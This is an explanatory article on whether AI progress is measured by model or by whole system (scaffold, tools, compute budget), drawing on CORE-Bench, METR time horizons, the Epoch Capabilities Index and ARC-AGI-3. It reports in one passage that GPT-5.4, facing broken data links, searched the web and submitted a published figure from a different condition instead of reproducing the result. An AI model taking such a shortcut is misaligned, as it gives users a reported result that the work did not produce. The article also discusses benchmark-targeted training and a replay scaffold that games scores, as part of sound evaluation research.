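# Measuring AI progress by model or by system, and what the choice does to forecasts

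## What counts as a model and what counts as a system

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence by giving successive AI models the same tests, called benchmarks, and plotting the scores against time. Forecasters then extend the line. Most of these models are large language models, such as GPT or Claude, which take in text and produce more text. A language model can answer an exam question by itself, but to repair software or rerun a scientific analysis, it needs other software to give it the task, run the commands it writes, return the results and end the session. The score on that kind of test therefore depends on both the model and the software around it.

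CORE-Bench tests whether an AI can reproduce the results of published papers from the papers' own code and data. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on a corrected version with 39 tasks, using two different programs and the same "medium" reasoning setting. The model solved 37 tasks (94.9%) in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own command-line coding tool, and 20 (51.3%) in CORE-Agent, which the benchmark's team had built to work with different models. With so few tasks, the 95% intervals are wide (83% to 99% and 36% to 66%), but they do not overlap. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, did better in CORE-Agent, scoring 100% there and 92.3% in Anthropic's own Claude Code, though with different reasoning settings.

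Whether 51% or 95% is the right score for GPT-5.4 at reproducing papers depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who wants to know what OpenAI's training produced will want every model tested in the same setup, kept as plain as possible, while someone who wants to know what AI could do in 2026 will use the best combination of model and setup anybody had. Each can draw a trend line through a series of such scores, and the two lines may have different slopes.

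### From pretraining to the finished system

A developer first pretrains a neural network by training it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model in the strict sense, which can continue a document but does not reliably follow instructions. GPT-2, released in 2019, is an example.

In post-training, the developer trains the base model further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a check, such as whether the code runs or the sum is right. Nearly every model the public can use is post-trained. Post-training has been taking over work from the software outside the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers increasingly train planning, tool use, checking and error recovery into the model itself. A developer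 can also tune a model to one particular program. The benchmark team's December 2025 post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, suggested such tuning as one possible reason Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% in Claude Code and only 42% in CORE-Agent. That remains a guess, and the gap is much smaller on the corrected 39-task version of the benchmark, where the model scored 89.7% in Claude Code and 82.1% in CORE-Agent.

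Many post-trained models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and whoever calls the model can often choose how much. The choice made little difference for GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI on CORE-Bench, which scored 92.3% at low effort, 94.9% at medium and 97.4% at high, a difference of one task each time. But effort labels are not comparable across tests. The public leaderboard for *CORE-Bench Hard*, an earlier version of the benchmark, defines "high" as 4,096 tokens of reasoning for models from companies other than OpenAI, while Nadgir and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 10,000.

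Around the model sits the scaffold, the software that supplies prompts, tools, memory and control flow. Many papers of 2026 call it a harness. Guo and colleagues break it into six jobs:

- turning the outside world into something the model can take in, such as an error log or a screenshot
- choosing what goes into the context, meaning the material in front of the model on a given call
- running the loop of steps, including retries and stopping
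- turning the model's output into real actions
- storing files, notes and history between steps
- checking, limiting or undoing what the model does

The tools are whatever the scaffold lets the model use, such as a command line, a Python interpreter, a browser, or an image viewer. They affect how a model works as well as what it can access. GPT-5.4 took its answer from an image of a figure in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs but in 1% of its Codex CLI runs, where it mostly used the code's text output. Reading an image was fairly reliable after the paper's code had run cleanly, but it succeeded only about half the time as a last resort. Nadgir and colleagues attribute most of CORE-Agent's shortfall to those last-resort attempts.

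The last layer is the computing budget, a cap on tokens, time or money. The computation a model uses while answering is called inference compute, to distinguish it from the computation used in training. When METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier AI models, compared scaffolds, it set a budget of 8 million tokens per run for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. It listed as a limitation that Claude Code and Codex might have needed more. A cap can make a run count as wrong even when the model has found the right answer. On one CORE-Bench task, Claude Opus 4.6 computed the correct value in Claude Code, but the 2,700-second limit ran out before the program collected it.

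A system is a model together with its scaffold, tools and computing budget. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, scaffolds or light further training. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) uses the phrase "elicitation gap" to describe how a published score mixes what the model can do with what its scaffold lets it do. To compare different kinds of improvement on one scale, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. If a better scaffold raises a score as much as using five times the training compute would, its compute-equivalent gain is 5.

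The literature uses "base model" in two senses. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, use it strictly when they describe a task in which an AI must turn the small version of GPT-2 into a chatbot that beats "the base model", meaning GPT-2 after pretraining alone. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) uses it more loosely, dividing an agent's capability between the scaffold and "the base model", which is whatever trained model sits inside the agent, post-training included. Training a model to reason at length is therefore an improvement over the base model in the strict sense, but part of the base model in the loose sense, where only the scaffold's contribution counts as an addition. A reader who carries a figure for "improvement over the base model" from one paper to another can easily credit the scaffold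 with gains that came from post-training.

### One run of an agent

An agent in this literature is a model in a scaffold that acts, sees the result, and acts again until the task is done or the budget gone. ReAct, a widely used pattern for this, has the model alternate between written reasoning and actions. One of the CORE-Bench tasks asks for an accuracy figure from a program that classifies data. GPT-5.4 solved it in Codex CLI in 69 messages, and the run fits the general pattern like this:

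1. The scaffold sends a first prompt with the task, standing instructions and a description of the tools. The scaffold's author wrote the instructions and picked the tools.
2. The model replies with a command, here one that runs the paper's demonstration script.
3. The scaffold finds the command in the reply and executes it. Its code also settles what happens when a reply contains no readable command: reject it, repair it or ask again.
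4. The script crashes, because the path to the working folder is longer than the 108 bytes that the operating system allows for one kind of connection. The scaffold passes the error message back, whole or trimmed.
5. The scaffold adds the message to the context and calls the model again. If the record of the run outgrows the context, a rule in the scaffold determines what to drop or summarise.
6. The model identifies the cause, changes one setting (the number of parallel loading processes, from 16 to zero) and reruns the script, which now finishes.
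7. The model submits its answer. Had it gone on too long, the scaffold would have stopped it.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts context construction, tool calls, parsing, retries, summarising and stopping as scaffold decisions. The model never receives the full state of the run, only the part that the scaffold puts in the context.

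In CORE-Agent the same model, GPT-5.4, failed the same task. The links to the data led to a folder that did not exist. Instead of fixing them, GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a figure from a different experimental condition. The scaffold may have caused the broken links, but Claude Opus 4.6 also encountered misdirected links in CORE-Agent, replaced them and passed. The failure depended on both the scaffold and the model, which is why Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the two effects are "not cleanly separable".

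The loop around a model can be simple or elaborate. Kwa and colleagues at METR ran most of their models in a plain loop called modular-public, in which the model writes one command at a time. OpenAI's o1 seemed to struggle with using tools and reacting to feedback, so they gave it another scaffold, Triframe. In Triframe, the model writes a plan, proposes six commands (three that follow the plan and three that ignore it), and scores each one twice. The scaffold then executes the command with the best average score. Triframe doesn't change the model's weights, but each step takes several times as much computation.

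Even in a plain question-and-answer test, the evaluator chooses settings around the model. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks and collects other people's results, got averages that differed from published ones and suspected that the cause was evaluation settings, such as the prompt wording and the temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of each token). Evaluators often don't report either of these.

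### From scores to a trend

Each point on a trend chart needs a score and a date. Kwa and colleagues date each result to the day the developer announced the model, which suits a chart of models. But if someone wrote a better scaffold half a year later, the higher score would be plotted at the old date, as though the better system had existed all along. For example, Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, but the model's best entry on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, is dated 1 May 2026. A chart of systems would use the later date.

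The vertical axis is harder, since most benchmarks run from 0% to 100% and models soon score near the top. Two measures avoid this problem, and much of the forecasting debate refers to one or the other.

The time horizon converts success rates into the length of task an agent can handle. Kwa and colleagues first had skilled professionals attempt most of 170 software and research tasks, from a second to 30 hours long, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For the remaining tasks they used estimates. They then ran each agent about eight times on each task, counted every run as a success or a failure, and fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

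p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. For o1, h was about 39 minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of roughly 0.6. With that slope and base-2 logarithms, an agent with o1's horizon would succeed on about 35% of tasks that take a person 78 minutes and about 80% of tasks that take 8 minutes. Base 2 is an inference, but it reproduces the paper's finding that 80% horizons are about five times shorter than 50% horizons.

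Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not how long the AI takes, which is usually much less. It also depends on the kind of task. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software work, and puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction.

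The time horizon describes an agent, which Kwa and colleagues define as a model plus a scaffold, although the charts show only the model's name. The scaffold has never been entirely constant. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that evaluators now try each new model on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a scaffold for it (ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code, Codex or another) and fix spurious failures. They then run it six times on each task in a separate main set, up to a token and time limit. The horizon therefore describes a model in a scaffold that METR judged suitable for it. This gives the model a better chance than a fixed scaffold would, but METR does far less searching than a company might do to get the best out of its own product.

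The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, deals with the crowded percentage scale by joining many benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, explain why one is not enough: a benchmark separates two models only while both score somewhere in the middle, and models pass through the middle quickly. Their remedy resembles chess ratings. Each model m gets one capability number C, each benchmark b gets a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

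performance(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)).

Two models that never took the same test can then be placed on one scale, provided that other models' results link their tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. The same ten-point gain in capability therefore adds 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. Epoch uses Bayesian methods to estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once from benchmark scores alone, without information about release dates or training compute. The zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch draws its trend line through the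 models that set a new record, and that line has risen 14 points a year since September 2024.

The ECI nominally measures models, with one number for each model name and release date, but some of the scores behind it come from systems. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests, from multiple-choice exams to agent tasks, including METR's time horizons and Terminal-Bench 2.0. Where a model has several results on one benchmark under different settings, Epoch takes the highest, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. Terminal-Bench 2.0 results are for pairs of a model and an agent program, and Epoch AI's own leaderboard for the benchmark shows only the best pair for each model. A model's ECI score can therefore include some of what the people who build agent programs achieve, and that share could change as agent benchmarks make up more of the list. Ho and colleagues acknowledge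 more generally that capability estimates can vary with how a model is evaluated.

### The range between the two ends

Zhang and colleagues write B(M, H) for the score of model M in scaffold H. Adding the computing budget c as a third argument gives B(M, H, c). A model-level measure fixes a minimal scaffold H₀ and a budget c₀ and reports B(M, H₀, c₀) for each new model, so that changes in the score are attributed to the model. A system-level measure reports the highest score that any combination of M, H and c has reached by each date. Many measures in use fit neither definition.

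| What gets the score | What the evaluator holds fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, strict sense | A bare prompt, no tools | GPT-2 on tasks of a few seconds |
| Post-trained model answering questions | Prompt and settings | Science exams such as GPQA Diamond |
| Model in one scaffold shared by all | Scaffold and budget | Command-line tasks run in Terminus 2 |
| Model across several scaffolds | The set of scaffolds | Factorial experiments |
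| Model in a scaffold chosen for it | The procedure for choosing | Time horizons |
| Model at its best recorded result | Only the model's name and release day | ECI |
| Best complete system at a date | Nothing but the tasks | Top entry of an open leaderboard |

A long series can shift from measuring models to measuring systems without anyone intending it. Kwa and colleagues could not run GPT-2 in their scaffold because its context was too short, so they assigned it zeros on all the longer tasks. Its time horizon of about two seconds is based on very short tasks with a simple prompt, while the later points on the same line come from agents with tools.

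The row for several scaffolds follows *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which recommends that anyone who wants to judge the underlying model test it in more than one scaffold and report how much the conclusions change. Zhang and colleagues accept either that design, which they call factorial, or a single "locked" scaffold for every model. They object to the usual practice of publishing one number and letting people read it as a measure of the model, the field's progress or a product. They argue that a number reported this way is well defined only as a measure of the complete agent.

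Terminal-Bench 2.1 shows both ends of the range, since it lists several models both in their developer's own program and in Terminus 2, the scaffold built by the benchmark's makers. In Terminus 2, Claude Fable 5 leads with 80.4% and GPT-5.5 has 78.2%. Across all entries, GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI is first with 83.4%, and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code has 83.1%. The order reverses, but each of these scores has a margin of error of two points or more, so neither lead means much. Models also don't always score higher in their developer's own program. Gemini 3 Pro scored 66.3% in Google's Gemini CLI and 74.4% in Terminus 2.

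Two evaluations can each hold the scaffold fixed and still differ in how much of the task the scaffold does. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares three levels of scaffolding. When the scaffold performs every critical step and the model only fills in templates, average scores are high and the models tie. Differences appear when the model does everything, including copying out the final records. But a weak model that makes copying errors then gets the same mark as one that made a bad decision, so a minimal scaffold tests clerical reliability along with judgement. The intermediate level separates the two failures by having the scaffold do the copying and leaving the one important decision to the model. Anyone measuring progress by model also has to choose how much the scaffold does, and the scores depend on that choice.

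## The case for measuring the model

Researchers who track progress by model use a simple, fixed scaffold and accept scores below the best achievable. They argue that this keeps scores comparable, measures only the model's own contribution, gives a quantity that people can predict, and tracks the improvements that spread most widely.

### Comparability

Suppose an evaluator runs an older model M₁ in scaffold H₁ and a newer model M₂ in scaffold H₂. Leaving out the computing budget, the difference between the two scores has two parts:

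B(M₂, H₂) − B(M₁, H₁) = [B(M₂, H₁) − B(M₁, H₁)] + [B(M₂, H₂) − B(M₂, H₁)]

The first bracket is the gain from putting the new model into the old scaffold, and the second is the gain from then changing the scaffold. The evaluator never ran M₂ in H₁, so neither bracket can be calculated. If both models run in H₁, the second bracket is zero and the whole difference comes from the model. Vats and Golev (2026) likewise state in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that a comparison of models is valid when the scaffold is fixed and otherwise mixes two effects.

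Changing the scaffold around a model can change its score substantially. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering tasks, Zhang and colleagues report 45.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% for the same model in Claude Code. A chart that plotted the first score one month and the second the next would show 9.5 points of progress without any new model. Papers often present a gain of 2 to 4 points as a meaningful advance.

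Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) faced this problem when they forecast agent scores. They ran 17 models in one simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and capped each run at 50 messages and 2 million tokens. In that scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, while the best public scaffold known to use that model reached 62.2%. The team kept both its own results and the public ones. They write that the public results follow the real frontier, but that the scaffold is almost always different from one point to the next.

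A fixed scaffold can still favor some models over others. On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 scored far higher than GPT-5.4 when both used the CORE-Agent scaffold, but the two scored almost the same in their own developers' programs. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports that rankings also changed with the scaffold in a test of whether agents follow banking conduct rules, which used four models, five scaffolds and 156 cases for each pairing. Qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first (93.6%) when the scaffold included a reviewer, and last (82.1%) when the model could reach the bank's policy only by searching for it. The statistical test for whether scaffolds affect models differently gave p = 0.07, so the paper treats the changes in rank as a warning about testing in a single scaffold and does not claim a precise order.

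*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) is broader, with 66 combinations of model and scaffold and 6,204 scored runs on three benchmarks. Both the ranking of models and the advantage of using a developer's own scaffold change with the setting, although some pairings do well throughout. The study suggests that, because models start nearly all repairs of their own mistakes, the outcome often depends on whether the scaffold reports the failure in a form the model can use. A scaffold that reports errors in the style one developer used in training could easily favour that developer's models.

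One reply is that many of a scaffold's faults affect every model alike, so they cancel out when models are compared. Vats and Golev found that each of three open-source scaffolds failed in its own characteristic way with both models they tested. But two models is a small sample, and the CORE-Bench result shows that a scaffold's faults can affect models very differently.

A better approach is to fix several scaffolds and run every model in all of them, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* did this on a small scale, with three models, four scaffolds and 15 customer-service tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 in all four scaffolds, by one task in three of them and by three tasks in the fourth. GPT-4o tied with Haiku in one scaffold, tied with Sonnet in another and came last in a third. With one attempt at each task, a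 one-task lead could be luck. Still, the results show that Sonnet led Haiku in every scaffold while GPT-4o's rank changed, which a single scaffold could not have shown. Four scaffolds require four times as many runs as one, and evaluators still have to choose which four.

A fixed scaffold can also become outdated. One written for the models of 2024 may lack what a model of 2026 could use, and the fixed series will then understate recent progress. A constant shortfall lowers every point by the same amount and leaves the slope unchanged, so the trend is distorted only if the shortfall grows or shrinks. The evidence on which way it goes is mixed. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. When a score of 0.8 counted as a pass, stronger models varied less between scaffolds (a rank correlation of −0.73 between average score and spread). When only full credit counted,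 the correlation was +0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten models. In the banking test, the choice of scaffold mattered for deepseek-v4-flash but made no detectable difference to its successor, v4.1. That result favors fixed scaffolds, but it comes from only one pair of models.

### Attribution

Any fixed scaffold, however elaborate, would satisfy the comparability argument. The attribution argument is against elaborate scaffolds. A scaffold written for a particular task contains its designers' understanding of that task, so attributing the score to the AI credits it with their understanding.

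*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which introduced a benchmark of small puzzle games, makes the fullest case for measuring the model. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and isn't told the rules or the goal. At least two of the about ten members of the public who tried each game solved it on first sight. The score for a level is the human action count divided by the AI's, with the result squared, so an AI that takes 100 moves where a person takes 10 earns 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning and tool calls inside the model don't lower the score.

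The foundation defines general intelligence as the ability to deal with problems that a system "was not specifically designed or trained for". On that definition, a score loses its meaning once somebody prepares the system for the test, and the foundation distinguishes two ways of doing so:

- Task-specific overfitting: the builders know the public games and the evaluator then tests the system on those same games. To show how little such a score is worth, the foundation released a scaffold that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.
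- Domain-specific overfitting: the builders prepare the system for games of this type in general, either by training a model on thousands of synthetic lookalikes or by writing suitable strategies into the scaffold.

The replay program is the extreme case, since all the intelligence in it came from people. The foundation argues that any custom scaffold contains some smaller share of the same thing, and that a future general AI would not need such help. The official leaderboard therefore gave every model the same five-sentence prompt and no tools. At release the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. (How to apply this rule to newer models became a matter of dispute later in 2026, which a later section covers.)

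An experiment supported the rule. The foundation paid researchers to build general scaffolds around three public games, then tested the scaffolds on the full public set, which the researchers had not had access to. One scaffold, from a team at Duke University, let the model write and run Python code to search its past moves for what it needed, because a long history of 64-by-64 grids soon fills a model's context. In a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the Duke scaffold and 97.1% with it. In another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the scaffold.

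The foundation concluded that the model can evidently read the grids and use the interface, since it played one game almost perfectly. It also concluded that custom scaffolds are no use for measuring progress towards general intelligence, because success on games the designers have seen does not carry over to games they have not seen.

The two reported games don't fully support the second conclusion, because they don't show that the designers' knowledge of particular games produced the 97.1%. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked on, so the 97.1% is a case of a scaffold carrying over to a new game. The test does show that the benefit can be enormous in one game and absent in another, and anyone who took the TR87 score as a measure of general ability would have been badly wrong.

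It is also hard to say how much of the designers' intelligence the Duke scaffold contained. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a separate list for results with custom scaffolds, describes the team's agent as a coding agent that uses search and Python scripting over game logs, a description that would fit many ordinary coding tools. Another agent on the list had nine skills mined from competition logs, and so far more borrowed knowledge, and scored 12.3% on the public games. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tests a case in between. Its agent writes a Python program that imitates the game, checks it against what it has observed, simplifies it and uses it to plan. Rodionov put in no logic for any particular game. But the method of modelling, checking, simplifying and planning is a person's idea about how to approach this kind of puzzle,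 and it is unclear whether the foundation's definition would count that as domain-specific.

The foundation agrees that scaffolds have economic value but expects the most general ideas in them to end up in the models. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way outside researchers prompted GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1. Such an idea does show up in a model-level series, but some years late and as progress in the model.

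A more serious difficulty is that developers can prepare a model for a benchmark as readily as they can tune a scaffold. The foundation suspects that this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of similar tasks, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the number-to-colour mapping from ARC tasks, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the mapping. Banning scaffolds would not remove the effects of this human effort aimed at the benchmark, because they are in the model's weights.

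Defenders of the model-level measure have a fair answer to part of this. A system contains a model, so training for the test also inflates system-level scores and is no reason to prefer them. Evaluators can also keep test material private and unlike anything public, which is why *ARC-AGI-3* has 110 private games and 25 public ones. And training for the test doesn't always have a visible effect on scores. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for such an effect in the AIME 2025 mathematics exam. They compared models released before and after the exam came out, using an older mathematics test to predict how well each should do. The later models did slightly better than predicted, but across 90 models the difference could have been chance (p = 0.15).

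Enforcement remains a problem. The foundation can refuse a custom scaffold because it can see one, but it can't see what a developer trained on. It also concedes that a model may be using its own tools behind the developer's interface, so a "model" on such a leaderboard is whatever responds when the evaluator calls that interface.

### Predictability

AI forecasters need a quantity that depends on something they can measure in advance. For models, the obvious candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates compute to performance, and developers have long used such curves within a single family of models, such as the small, medium and large versions of Llama 2. The curves differ between families because some developers get more performance out of each operation than others.

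Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a way to analyze the families together without training any models. They collected scores for 77 base models, in the strict sense, from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first component, which Ruan and colleagues call general capability, is roughly a weighted average of all the tests. It explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three components together explained about 97%.

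Their observational scaling law has two steps. For a model m in family f, trained with compute C, capability S is

S_m ≈ θ_f · log C_m + ν_f

and the accuracy on some harder task is

accuracy_m ≈ σ(β · S_m + α)

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the time-horizon formula. The coefficients θ and ν differ from family to family. The coefficients β and α belong to the task and are the same for everyone. (In the full version S is a list of three numbers, one for each component.) Within a family the first component rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with R² above 0.9.

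For example, suppose capability is log₁₀ C − 20 in family A and log₁₀ C − 19.5 in family B, where C is the number of operations. With 10²³ operations, A reaches 3.0 and B reaches 3.5. To match B, A would need 10^23.5 operations, about 3.2 times as many. Ruan and colleagues use this conversion to express every model's capability as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it.

Ruan and colleagues' result on agents matters most to the case for measuring by model. They fitted the second step to weaker instruction-tuned models and predicted GPT-4's scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of agent tasks. The predictions were close and relied heavily on programming ability. If simple tests of a model can predict how well it will do as an agent, a forecaster may not need to follow every scaffold. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their work covers basic prompting and simple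 scaffolds but leaves out fine-tuning and heavier use of inference compute. Systems have since gained a good deal from both.

A forecaster can estimate how much compute developers will buy in 2028, but has no comparable figure for how good the prompts and tools in their scaffolds will be. Guo and colleagues report that a scaffold's complexity does not predict its effectiveness, and that a minimal one with well-chosen commands can do nearly as well as a full-featured framework.

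With one capability number per model, researchers can also separate the sources of progress. Ho and colleagues combined their capability numbers with data on training compute and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. They attribute the fall to better software, chiefly better training methods. If a better scaffold raised some benchmark scores, the factor of six would include that gain too, which is a good reason to keep the scaffold fixed.

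Later work has both supported and narrowed the original finding. Zhang, Jin and colleagues studied about 7,000 models to find how high post-trained models score for a given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted an S-curve through the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute, then checked whether later models stayed under it. On four of six benchmarks they did, with the share below the curve within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard mathematics, however, the ceiling kept rising. In a separate fit by model size, the attainable score on hard mathematics for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. Some of that rise may come from training small models on more data, but compute alone clearly did not set a lasting limit.

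They also found that scores tracked compute less closely for raw pretrained models than for post-trained ones, and a base model with more compute quite often scored below one with less. The predictability argument therefore supports measuring the post-trained model rather than the base model.

The most accurate method that Pimpale and colleagues tested predicts benchmark scores from release date, not compute. They fitted six forecasting methods to the older of 38 models and checked the forecasts against the newer ones. The best method used release date to predict the first principal component, then used that to predict the benchmark score. Its typical error on frontier models was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 10.5 when starting from compute. Without the intermediate step, compute did slightly better than date, with errors of 11.9 and 12.5 points respectively. They suggest that date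 works because it stands in for better algorithms as well as more compute. A forecast from dates still works, but it extrapolates a trend and lacks the advantage claimed for compute, that the forecast rests on a measurable cause. Some published forecasts do use compute, and a later section identifies them.

Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the first component mostly stands in for model size. If so, the finding that it rises with compute is partly circular, since bigger models take more compute to train. His alternative treats size as one influence on capability and allows for errors in the benchmarks, and it predicted scores on tests left out of the fit better than observational scaling laws did. It still measures capability at the model level, so his criticism applies to how that capability is estimated and doesn't weaken the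 case for measuring it.

### Generality

A company that puts a better model into its customer-service agent, coding tool and research assistant can expect all three to improve, whereas a scaffold written for repairing software will do little for customer service. If that is right, the model is the part of the system to watch, because improvements in it carry over to many uses.

Evidence for the first half comes from putting successive models into an unchanged scaffold. Guo and colleagues report that SWE-agent, a software-repair scaffold, with some added tools, scored 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. The much smaller mini-SWE-agent scored 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. Changing the scaffold usually made less difference. The scores developers reported for Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were only 2 to 3 points above what the same models got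 in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold. The gap was 7 points for GPT-5 variants, though versions and settings differed, and the older GPT-4o ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. All of these figures are for software repair, so they can't show whether an improvement reaches other fields.

Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* covers 17 benchmarks and finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of them. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a model that ranks high in mathematics tends to rank high in programming too.

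*Agent Evaluation Reliability* separates scaffolds' effects across a whole benchmark from their effects on particular tasks. It gives an 84% probability that scaffolds cause more task-by-task variation than models do, which fits the view that a scaffold's help is specific to certain tasks. However, it gives even odds on whether models or scaffolds make the larger difference across the whole benchmark, which is too weak a result to establish the generality argument.

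The correlations also have more than one possible explanation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* repeated the component analysis on benchmarks from 2023 onwards. The first component explained about half the variation, well below the 80% that Ruan and colleagues found on older and simpler tests. The second, which was only borderline significant, separated models that were good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. The author takes this as slight evidence about why scores rise together. A single deep ability may be behind them, or developers may be improving many unrelated abilities at the same time because customers want them all, with separate data and work for each. Both would produce the same correlations. In the second case, a new model is better at everything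 only because its developer paid for each improvement, and a forecaster who extends the trend is assuming that developers will keep paying.

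## The case for measuring the whole system

Those who track progress by system argue that a measure of progress should follow what people can do with AI at each date, which depends on the model and on the software and budget around it. Hardly anyone outside an evaluation team uses a model in the plain scaffold that the team chose for fairness. Those who favor measuring by system can still accept most of the case for measuring by model, including that a fixed scaffold makes models easier to compare and that a better model improves many products at once.

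### What users, employers and attackers get

A law firm that buys an AI product gets a model connected to the firm's own files, with a search tool, some checks on the output and a spending limit for each query. Whether the product takes over any work depends on how well the whole system performs. Such systems were already common in early 2024. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) report in *The shift from models to compound AI systems* that 60% of businesses' language-model applications fetched documents for the model to read, and 30% used chains of several steps. The figures came from their colleagues at Databricks, a data-software company.

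The same reasoning applies more strongly to misuse. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, point out that few organisations could afford to train a frontier model (they put GPT-4's compute at about $50 million), while a great many could improve one after its release. One of their examples is a chemistry agent that combined several copies of GPT-4 with web search, hardware manuals and a liquid-handling robot. Asked to make ibuprofen, it could look up a procedure and write the code for the robot, which a bare model cannot do.

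They therefore want evaluators to test for dangerous abilities with the best techniques available and to treat the result as a lower bound, since somebody may later find a better technique. They also suggest a safety buffer, so that protective measures start before a model's abilities reach a dangerous level. Anthropic's 2023 policy did this by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time.

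The argument for measuring the whole system is weaker for employers. The best system on record at a given date may be one that a research team spent months tuning, and most firms will be using something older and worse. A system-level series tracks what the best-equipped user has. That is the right measure when one skilled attacker could do great harm, but it is a poor guide to what the average office has.

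Forecasters also have reason to watch systems because ideas tend to appear there before they appear in models. CSET's *AI System to Model Innovation*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that communities spreading new ways of building systems could give early warning of what frontier models will later do. Step-by-step reasoning, for instance, was a prompting technique years before it became part of o1.

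### Compound AI systems

The best-known early statement of this position is a post by Zaharia and colleagues, published on the blog of Berkeley's AI research group. They define a compound AI system as one that tackles a task with several interacting components, such as repeated calls to a model, a program that retrieves documents, or outside tools. They observed that a growing share of record results came from such systems. Google's AlphaCode 2, for instance, generated up to a million candidate programs for a coding problem, filtered and scored them, and reached the 85th percentile of human contestants.

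They give four reasons why developers build systems instead of waiting for a better model:

- Some tasks respond better to engineering than to training. In an invented example, a model solves 30% of coding-contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise that to 35%, while a system that samples many programs and tests each one might reach 80% with the existing model.
- A model's knowledge stops at its training data. A search component can add today's news, or restrict answers to files that a particular user may see.
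- Developers can control a system more tightly, for example by filtering the output or checking facts against a source.
- A model has a fixed quality and price, while some applications need something cheaper and others would gladly pay more.

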